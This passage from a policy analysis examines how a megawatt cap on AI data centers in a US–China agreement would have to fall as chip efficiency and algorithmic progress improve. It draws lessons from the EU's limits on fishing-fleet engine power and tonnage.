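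Holding the two parties' total constant would be almost as hard on B. At a starting ratio of 9.4, A has about 90% of the total, so the cap would have to fall by 27% in the first year. The required cut approaches 29% as A's share rises.

The proof holds only if both parties are using their whole caps and the cuts don't affect either side's fleet efficiency. If one party has too few chips to use its whole cap, such as an all-Ascend fleet under a 5 GW cap, a common cut wouldn't reduce its compute at first, so the ratio would initially move in its favor. The cuts might also affect fleet efficiency, because a falling cap gives both parties more reason to replace old chips quickly, and a party with an Nvidia fleet can probably get new chips faster than one with an Ascend fleet.

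Each party also has to cut its cap by the same percentage. If one party's cap is 1,000 MW and the other's is 500 MW, and each gives up 250 MW, the ratio of their caps rises from 2 to 3.

### Unequal caps and unequal schedules

Each party's cap would need its own schedule to keep the ratio of A's compute to B's from growing. If efficiency grows by 40% a year for A and 15% for B, A's cap would have to fall by 29% a year and B's by 13%. After five years, two caps of 1,000 MW would become 186 MW for A and 497 MW for B, and each party would have as much compute as it started with.

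This would keep the gap at its present size but not close it. To match the Nvidia side's compute in FP8, the Ascend side would need 9.4 GW for every gigawatt of Nvidia's. In BF16 it would need 4.0 GW. If the Atlas 950 cabinet actually draws 58 kW, the FP8 figure would be 5.4 GW. With all the cabinets at their rated power and the same growth rates as before, the FP8 caps would have to fall over five years to 186 MW for Nvidia and about 4,700 MW for Ascend.

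An American negotiator could object that such an arrangement rewards the less efficient side with more electricity. And if China found a way to fill 9.4 GW with Rubin chips, by smuggling or after a change in export controls, it would have over nine times as much compute as the United States. To accept the larger cap, the United States would have to be sure which chips were in use, and a power meter can't identify them. Parity might be the hardest part to accept politically. Scher and colleagues list as one drawback of their own draft that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

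China could object to equal caps because they would lock in a lead that partly comes from US export controls. It might dislike separate schedules almost as much. If its cap fell in step with Huawei's progress, every improvement Huawei made would reduce the megawatts China was allowed. If the schedule were fixed in advance at 13% a year, Huawei could keep whatever it gained beyond 15% growth, but the treaty would contain an official forecast that Chinese chips would fall further behind.

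China and the United States would also argue about the measurements, with China preferring the FP8 ratio at rated power and the United States preferring BF16 or metered power. Scher and colleagues worry that even using different inspection methods at different sites could make an agreement look unfair. A ninefold difference in permitted power would be much harder to defend.

A larger Chinese cap would at least do the United States little harm at first, because Huawei would need about four years at its 2026 production rate to make enough chips to use 9.4 GW. But by then the extra megawatts would be valuable, and China would be unlikely to give them back.

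### Idle sites and faster replacement

After five years under the 40% schedule, a party that started with 1 GW of AI data centers could no longer use 814 MW of its buildings, cooling and grid connections for AI. It could rent them to other industries or fill them with ordinary servers. However, the draft by Scher and colleagues calls for parties to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers, because mixing them can make the chips' use harder to verify. An operator would therefore probably do better to close whole sites than to run all of them partly empty, and inspectors would have fewer places to watch.

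The empty sites would also make it easier to abandon the agreement. Refilling 814 MW would take about 330,000 Rubin GPUs at Nvidia's density, or three weeks of Nvidia's 2026 output. A side using Ascend chips would need about 520,000, or four months of Huawei's. Removing transformers and cooling equipment would slow refilling, but it would destroy property the owners might want to reuse. Alternatively, the parties could limit the number of chips. Under a proposal by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could jointly cap annual chip production at a level that covers replacements and modest growth but leaves little for stockpiling.

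Operators could offset part of the cuts by replacing chips sooner. Suppose efficiency grows by 40% a year, the cap falls by 29% a year, and a party buys new chips every year and keeps them all for the same number of years. Each year's purchase then supplies the same compute as the last with 29% less power. If the party keeps chips for five years, the oldest fifth of its compute uses 35% of its power and the newest fifth uses 9%. Retiring the oldest chips frees enough power to meet the next cut and run the next purchase.

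Under the falling cap, a party that keeps its chips for five years has a fleet that is on average about 46% as efficient as the newest chips. If it keeps them for only two years, the average is 83%. Switching from five years to two could therefore raise its compute by 82% under the same cap. It could do this only once, but the gain would cancel nearly two years of cuts. A party with 1 GW would have to buy 417 MW of new chips in a year instead of 91 MW. At $20,000 per kilowatt, that would cost about $8.3 billion instead of $1.8 billion.

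### Checking that chips are really off

A meter at a declared site shows whether power use has fallen, but not where the unused chips went. The first cut in the 40% schedule takes 286 MW out of a 1 GW fleet. The chips that used this power would fill 29 sites of just under 10 MW each, and Koopmanschap and Barten found satellite detection unreliable below 10 MW.

A falling cap therefore needs rules about chips as well as power. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify that the owner has destroyed it. Each country updates its register of chips at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any. If inspectors can't establish what hardware is doing, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors or approved devices check continually that it stays off.

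Closing a whole site is the easiest case, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it reliable even when other monitoring methods fail, because an operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. Switching off only some racks gives less certainty, since the rest of the hall still has power and somebody could reconnect the disconnected racks.

Undeclared sites matter more as the cap falls. A hidden 10 MW site equals 1% of a 1,000 MW cap, about 5% of a 186 MW cap and nearly a third of a 31 MW cap. Inspectors would therefore have to get better at finding small sites each year to provide the same assurance.

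The draft also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, partly because such chips make data centers easier to hide. If the restriction worked, g would fall toward zero, and a cap could stay almost fixed once operators had finished replacing their older chips. Enforcing the restriction would be a large task. Scher and colleagues estimate that the relevant hardware companies employ about a million people, though only a few thousand researchers may be crucial. They suggest monitoring the companies rather than the individuals.

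### Algorithmic progress

Even if a schedule held compute constant, AI models would keep improving. Better training methods and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the number of operations needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level of accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law would have improved hardware efficiency by a factor of 11 over the same period.

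Hernandez and Brown point out that the two gains multiply. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, holding capability constant takes a larger cut in the cap:

yearly cut = 1 − 1 ÷ ((1 + g) × a)

If performance per watt grows 40% a year and *a* = 3, the cap would have to fall 76% a year (1 − 1 ÷ 4.2) to cancel the gain. A 1 GW cap would fall to 238 MW after one year, 57 MW after two and 13 MW after three. After five years it would be about 0.8 MW, enough for three Vera Rubin racks.

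The factor of 3 is an older estimate for language models, based on data from 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates are higher and extremely uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. To separate the effects of compute and better methods, they looked at three families of Llama models. Meta used the same training recipe at different sizes within each family, so the differences in capability should come mostly from compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues attributed the progress among leading models that compute didn't explain to algorithms and data.

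Their central estimate is a factor of 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The range is wide mainly because the three families give different estimates. The first two generations of Llama models imply a factor of 4 or 5, while Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the researchers can't explain the difference. For the models with the best algorithms at each point in time, instead of the most capable models, they got a factor of 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

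The same study estimates that leading models would gain about 0.3 points a year (0.1 to 0.5) on its scale if training compute were frozen. They recently gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. By the central figures, a cap schedule that canceled all hardware progress would still leave more than half of the recent rate of improvement.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method and gets higher figures. For each of several capability levels, the author took the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of 60 in an average that gives some capability levels more weight. Taking other research into account, the author expects it to fall by a factor of about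 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

This measures catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. That rate matters if the aim is to keep other developers from matching existing models. It matters less for how quickly the best models would improve under a cap. A developer can use little compute to reproduce old capabilities by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, but it needs the larger model first.

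Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates, which run from 1.1 to 300 a year. Its best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 and the caveat that this guess might change from day to day. The next table assumes that performance per watt grows by 40% a year.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Yearly cut, cap in megawatts | Yearly cut, cap in FLOP/s | Time for a 1 GW cap to reach 10 MW |
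|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | none | 29% | none | 13.7 years |
| Older estimate (2012–2023) | 3x | 76% | 67% | 3.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6x | 88% | 83% | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10x | 93% | 90% | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, expected | 20x | 96% | 95% | 1.4 years |
| MIRI, highest | 60x | 99% | 98% | 1.0 years |

At 10 MW, a party's entire permitted capacity would fit into one site that satellites might miss. On any of these estimates, a schedule meant to hold capability constant would lower the cap to 10 MW within about three years. Even at a factor of 2, the low end of both Epoch AI's and MIRI's intervals, it would take only four and a half years.

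A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress, in which case these cuts are too steep. Epoch AI describes experiments in which modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in a training run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If many innovations help more in larger runs, part of what researchers measured as algorithmic progress came from rapidly growing training runs, and that part would stop when the runs stopped growing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also finds that some improvements help little at small scale, or even do harm. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, and they would have less of it under a falling cap.

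Other evidence suggests that progress would continue. According to Epoch AI, models improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. The transformer experiments were also small, so the researchers had to extrapolate from at most 10^18 operations to 10^23. The steepest cuts in the table are therefore probably excessive for a party with little compute for experiments, but assuming no algorithmic progress would be much too optimistic.

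Caps written in compute have the same problem. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could in five years produce a model that would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the chip clusters inspectors must monitor would shrink by a factor of 3 each year. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall below a single H100 within three years, and they warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

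Writing the cap in FLOP/s instead of megawatts removes the need to offset better chips, but better chips account for the smaller part of the required cut. If chip efficiency grows 40% a year, then at a factor of 3 the yearly cut shrinks only from 76% to 67%. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10, it shrinks from 93% to 90%.

Scher and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware won't work for long unless governments also restrict research into better training methods. In their view, sudden advances are a greater danger than steady progress, because governments can't build them into a schedule. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They think governments could monitor the most important researchers, since the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But they expect small projects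 on unfamiliar approaches to be much harder to find, because these might need only a few people and common hardware.

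## What happened when other fixed limits met improving technology?

The European Union has limited its fishing fleet's engine power, in kilowatts, for about four decades. By most estimates, vessels have become 2% to 4% better at catching fish each year in that time. In 2008 the fleet had 29% less engine power and tonnage than in 1992, yet it could probably catch more. AI chips improve about ten times as fast as fishing vessels, so a fixed megawatt cap could loosen as much in a year and a half as the EU's fishing limits did in sixteen years.

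### Why fishing is the closest precedent

EU law measures a fleet's capacity by gross tonnage (GT), a measure of its vessels' enclosed volume, and by the maximum power of their engines in kilowatts. An owner who stays within limits on these inputs can still catch more fish by fitting better sonar or nets, just as an operator under a megawatt cap can compute more by installing more efficient chips.

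Three other well-known limits are less similar to a power cap. For decades the United States required licenses to export computers above a certain performance, and it repeatedly raised the threshold as ordinary machines caught up. A fixed performance limit gets tighter as technology improves, which is the opposite of what happens with a power limit. The EU's Emissions Trading System lowers its cap every year, as a megawatt cap with scheduled cuts would, but it limits emissions directly, so more efficient factories don't weaken it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is closer to a power cap, because it limited the tonnage of warships but let designers get more fighting power from each ton. However, warships take years to build and serve for decades, so a navy can't replace its fleet nearly as fast as an operator can replace chips.

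### From scheduled cuts to ceilings

The EU first tried scheduled reductions, requiring member countries from 1983 to 2002 to cut their fishing fleets to targets set in a series of multiyear programs. In 2002 the European Commission concluded that the programs had failed to stop effective fishing capacity from growing, and the EU dropped them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets* (2011).

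Since then each country has had a ceiling on its fleet's total tonnage and engine power. Under an "entry–exit" rule, a new vessel can join the fleet only if vessels with at least the same tonnage and power leave it. If a government pays an owner to scrap a vessel, the country's ceiling falls by that vessel's capacity, so nobody can use the subsidy to make room for a replacement.

The entry–exit rule counts a new kilowatt as equal to an old one. *How to ensure sustainable fisheries while renewing the EU fishing fleet* (Bastardie, Wakeford and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumes the new vessel is no better at catching fish than the one it replaces. A megawatt cap would rest on the same assumption about racks of chips, and the error would be larger because chips improve faster. After about four years of progress, replacing a megawatt of H100s with a megawatt of Rubin chips at their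 higher power setting gives 2.8 times as much 8-bit compute, while a fishing vessel improving at 3% a year becomes only 13% more effective over four years.

### How fast fishing power rises

Fisheries scientists write the catch as a product:

catch = catchability × fishing effort × density of fish

Fishing effort can be measured in hours, days at sea, hooks or kilowatt-days. Catchability is the fraction of the fish stock that one unit of effort removes, and it corresponds to performance per watt under a megawatt cap. A slow rise in catchability is called technological creep or effort creep.

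*Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE* (Hoyle, 2024), a review for the organizations that manage tuna fishing, attributes the increase to a series of new technologies. Radio may have doubled the fishing power of Japanese purse seiners (vessels that surround a school with a net) in the 1950s. Later gains came from satellite navigation, sonar, less visible lines and satellite images of the sea surface.

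Crews also need time to learn to use new equipment. In an Australian prawn fishery, a GPS receiver alone made trawlers 4% more effective. Adding a plotter, which draws the vessel's track on a chart, raised the total gain to 7% in the first year of use, 9% in the second and 12% in the third. AI operators similarly keep getting more from the same chips as they tune their software.

Most estimates of the overall rate are within a few percentage points of each other:

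- The Commission estimated about 3% a year for EU vessels in 2008.
- Eigaard and colleagues (2014), in *Technological development in fisheries management*, put the average for commercial vessels at 3.2%.
- Palomares and Pauly (2019) reviewed 51 estimates and found that most were between 2% and 4%, according to Hoyle.
- *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* gives an average of 3.5%, with 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones.

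The highest global estimate comes from *A coupled human-Earth model perspective on long-term trends*, which simulated the world's fisheries with catchability rising by 2%, 5% or 8% a year. Hoyle reports that 5% best explained the growth of the catch in the 20th century. Part of that growth came from more efficient fishing methods replacing less efficient ones, so the 5% rate overstates how much each method improved.

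Shorter studies tend to find faster creep. Palomares and Pauly fitted a curve to their 51 estimates:

yearly creep (%) = 13.8 × (years studied)^−0.511

The curve gives 4.3% for a ten-year study and 1.3% for one that covers a century. One suggested explanation is that researchers tend to study creep when an effective new technology has just arrived, which inflates the short-run figures. But Hoyle thinks the long-run figures are probably too low, because long studies often miss equipment added to existing vessels and the knowledge that crews build up. A negotiator who estimated chip progress in the year after a new Nvidia generation would likewise get an inflated figure, while one who looked only at specification sheets would miss software gains and get a figure that was too low.

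The rate also depends on how effort is measured and on the species of fish. A crew that learns to set its nets more often each day becomes more effective per day but not per set. Changes in bait may have roughly doubled Japanese longliners' catchability for bigeye tuna while halving it for yellowfin. Improvements in chips similarly depend on the number format: Rubin improved greatly on its predecessor in FP8 but hardly at all in BF16.

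Even creep of 2% a year doubles a boat's fishing power in 35 years. Deng Palomares, the 2019 study's lead author, said in a University of British Columbia statement that ten boats have the fishing power of twenty a generation later, and of forty a generation after that.

### A smaller fleet that could catch more

The auditors combined the Commission's 3% with the shrinking of the fleet. Over 16 years, from 1992 to 2008, 3% a year compounds to about 60%. The fleet of the twelve countries that belonged to the EU in 1992 shrank by 29% in tonnage and engine power, so its ability to catch fish rose by 14% (1.60 × 0.71 = 1.14). The fleet would have had to shrink by 37.5% to keep that ability constant.

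The 14% figure is less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on the assumed rate of creep. The next table repeats the auditors' calculation with other published rates.

| Yearly creep | Gain per vessel, 1992–2008 | Fleet's catching power in 2008 (1992 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 25% | 89 |
| 2% | 37% | 97 |
| 3% | 60% | 114 |
| 4% | 87% | 133 |
| 5% | 118% | 155 |

If the rate of creep was below about 2.2%, the cuts reduced the fleet's catching power. The EU knew its fleet's tonnage and engine power over those 16 years, but whether the cuts achieved anything depends on a difference of one percentage point in the rate of creep, which scientists still dispute.

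The same problem appeared between 2007 and 2010, when the Commission aimed to cut the fleet's tonnage by 7%, or 140,000 GT. By the end of 2009 the fleet had shrunk by 138,427 GT, almost meeting the target early. But technological improvements of 3% a year would have raised each vessel's catching power by about 9% over three years, leaving the fleet's total catching power about 2% higher than before. The auditors concluded that real fishing capacity was still growing.

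Meanwhile, the ceilings had stopped restraining anyone. At the end of 2009, the EU fleet's tonnage was at 90% of the ceiling under the entry–exit rule, so countries could have added almost 200,000 GT without breaking it. This gap existed because the ceilings had fallen less than the fleet's tonnage. Creep was one reason, but owners also left the industry because fish were scarce and fuel was expensive, and governments paid many of them to scrap their vessels.

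The EU's ceilings on fishing fleets still don't constrain them. The European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026) reports that every coastal country's fleet was under its ceiling in December 2024. Bastardie and colleagues note that tonnage and engine power have fallen in all 22 of these countries since 2000, but that this hasn't brought the fleet into balance with the fish available.

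Unused capacity can also allow growth later. Some people in the fishing industry want more tonnage for cleaner engines and better cabins, and Bastardie and colleagues think governments could assign part of the unused margin to such vessels, though they consider it optimistic to assume that owners wouldn't also use the extra tonnage to catch more fish. Seas At Risk, a campaign group, finds that switching to cleaner energy doesn't require higher ceilings. In its most ambitious scenario, only Poland would exceed its limit, and only slightly. An all-Ascend fleet under a 5 GW cap would similarly have unused capacity, which it could fill as soon as Huawei made enough chips.

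### Limits on the catch

Fish stocks have recovered in much of the EU even though the ceilings were slack. In the north-east Atlantic, countries were overfishing 67.5% of the assessed stocks in 2003 and 31% in 2024. The Commission credits restrictions on fishing effort, better monitoring, and catch limits that follow scientific advice more closely. In 2005, ministers set catch limits 59% above sustainable levels. The Commission is assessing its own policy, but the stock estimates come from scientific bodies.

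Catch limits restrict how much fish is caught, so better equipment doesn't loosen them. The auditors mention profitable fleets of large vessels in the north-east Atlantic that have far more capacity than their quotas require. The stocks they target remain within sustainable limits. Excess capacity still makes quotas harder to enforce, because crews can easily catch more than they are allowed.

A comparison between regions gives some further support. The north-east Atlantic relies mostly on catch quotas, while the Mediterranean has many small vessels and landing sites and relies more on restricting gear and effort. In 2022, 20% of the Atlantic fleet groups that Bastardie and colleagues could assess depended too heavily on overfished stocks, compared with 88% of the vessels in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. These figures are only roughly comparable because one is a share of groups and the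 other a share of vessels, and the regions differ in many other ways. Fishing pressure in the Mediterranean has also fallen, from almost double the target level in 2007 to 8% below it in 2023.

Denmark reduced its fishing capacity by giving vessel owners quotas they could trade. An owner could buy another's quota and fish it with fewer vessels. The fleet's tonnage fell by 27% between 2003 and 2009, mostly without public money for scrapping, and Denmark reported that capacity was largely in balance with the available fish. Norway also uses transferable licenses. The auditors caution that these schemes suit particular fisheries and might not work as well where vessels catch many species together.

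The nearest AI equivalent of a catch quota is a limit on the operations used in a training run. Better algorithms loosen such a limit, but better chips don't.

### Kilowatts on paper

A limit in kilowatts also depends on honest measurement. The auditors reported in 2011 that the European Commission believed many engines' power was not properly measured. By the end of November 2012, eleven countries had adopted plans to check engines by sampling, nine had promised to adopt them, and two had done neither (European Commission, 2013).

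A study of 15 countries, completed in June 2019, then measured engines directly and found that most of the vessels it checked had more power than their certificates and licenses stated. The Commission (2026) describes a "systematic lack of a culture of compliance" and says certification does not guarantee that an engine stays within its certified power. It set up a working group of national experts in September 2022, and another expert group endorsed common guidance for inspectors in March 2025.

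A megawatt cap could avoid much of this problem if it limited the power a site actually draws. A fishing vessel's kilowatts are a rating for an engine that runs mostly far from inspectors, while a data center draws its power through a few fixed connections. The fishing record is a stronger warning against a cap on the rated power of chips, because such a cap would give owners a reason to certify chips at a low power setting and run them at a higher one.

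### Why the EU kept a poor measure

When the EU reformed its fisheries policy in 2013, it kept tonnage and engine power as its measures of fishing capacity, although their weakness was already public. The Commission had acknowledged in 2002 that effective capacity was growing, and the auditors had criticized the definition of capacity in 2011.

Kilowatts and tonnage are simple measures, and even the auditors accept that this makes them convenient for tracking fleets. Better measures would have to account for nets, electronics and perhaps skill. CINEA's EU-commissioned *Study on European Union's fishing fleet* (2026) looks at alternatives, and Bastardie and colleagues also want to monitor more than kilowatts and tonnage. But CFFA's *Can the EU modernise its fishing fleet without increasing fishing pressure* argues that better indicators would need stronger monitoring and verification, when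 governments already struggle to check the simple ones.

Correcting the old measure for creep is also difficult, because people have to agree on a rate. In 2020, scientists on the Indian Ocean tuna commission's working party could not agree on how to include creep in an assessment of skipjack tuna, so their report described the disagreement. Hoyle recommends testing a range of rates from low to high and notes that zero is rarely plausible. Negotiators who index a megawatt cap to chip efficiency would face a similar argument with much more at stake. They would have better data, though, because anyone can meter old and new chips running the same standard workload, a kind of controlled comparison that isn't possible between a 1992 trawler and a 2008 trawler.

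Another option is to restrict the technology itself. According to a history Hoyle cites, laws against technical change kept the Dutch herring fishery's methods almost unchanged for more than 300 years. The EU has tried a milder restriction, allowing its fisheries fund to pay for new equipment on a vessel only if the equipment didn't increase the vessel's ability to catch fish. The auditors found that some investments could increase it anyway, because improving safety or fuel use can also help a crew fish. A ban on more efficient AI chips would face the same difficulty, since a chip that saves electricity also allows more compute under a cap.

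### Where fishing differs from computing

As fishing fleets become more effective, fish become scarcer and each day at sea brings in less. Hoyle cites an estimate that the world's catch per unit of engine power and time was lower in 2012 than in 1950, despite new technology. A data center, by contrast, doesn't use up a stock of computation, so its operator keeps the whole gain from a better chip.

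The EU can pass binding laws, pay owners to scrap vessels and withhold funds. An agreement between rival countries would probably lack these powers, and even with them the EU's capacity limits failed to keep up with creep. On the other hand, the EU has to monitor almost 69,000 vessels, far more than there are large AI data centers. Countries also have more reason to exploit a loose measure and resist a correction in AI than in fishing, because a country that falls behind in AI may fear for its security, not just lose income.

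### How often to review a cap

The next table shows how long one unit of permitted power takes to produce more, at rates of improvement typical of fishing vessels and AI hardware.

| Yearly improvement | 10% more | 60% more | Twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (fishing vessels) | 3.2 years | 16 years | 23 years |
| 10% (Nvidia chips in BF16) | 1 year | 4.9 years | 7.3 years |
| 34% (AI supercomputers) | 4 months | 19 months | 2.4 years |
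| 40% (leading AI chips) | 3 months | 17 months | 2.1 years |

If technology improves by 3% a year, a fixed limit loosens by 9% between negotiations held every three years. At 40% a year, the newest chips do 2.7 times as much work per watt by the next negotiation. Operators replace chips gradually, so a fleet that starts out new takes two to three years to become 60% more efficient, which gives negotiators a little more time.

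The EU took six years to turn its engine study into common guidance. A delay that long would weaken a cap on AI compute far more than a limit on fishing, because fishing vessels improve by about 18% in six years, while chips improving at 40% a year would become almost seven times as efficient.

The EU's scheduled cuts were too small to offset the gains from technology, so they don't show that schedules are useless. At 3% creep, the fleet needed to shrink by 2.9% a year, but it shrank by about 2.1%. Hoyle also cites research on 53 technologies in which progress wandered randomly around an exponential trend. That makes a constant yearly cut a reasonable starting point, but the forecast behind it becomes less reliable the longer it runs.

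If the cap already falls in line with expected efficiency gains, a review only has to correct the forecast error. If efficiency grows 60% a year instead of the expected 40%, the error is 14% after one year, equal to about four and a half years of fishing creep, and after three years it equals more than 13 years of creep. Annual reviews look adequate for a cap that falls by default, but a flat cap would need correcting every few months to stay within 10% of its target.

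Frequent reviews didn't help the EU much, because they had weak consequences. Countries report every year on whether their fleets match the available fish, and a scientific committee checks the reports. A country with too much capacity must submit a plan to reduce it. In the Commission's latest assessment, Belgium had not submitted a plan even though some of its fleet groups appeared out of balance, and the Commission described Bulgaria's plan as largely a statement of intent. None of these steps automatically lowers a ceiling to account for creep. Compute per megawatt could grow by a third or more during a year's delay, so an AI agreement would need to state in advance how much the cap changes when measured efficiency differs from the forecast.
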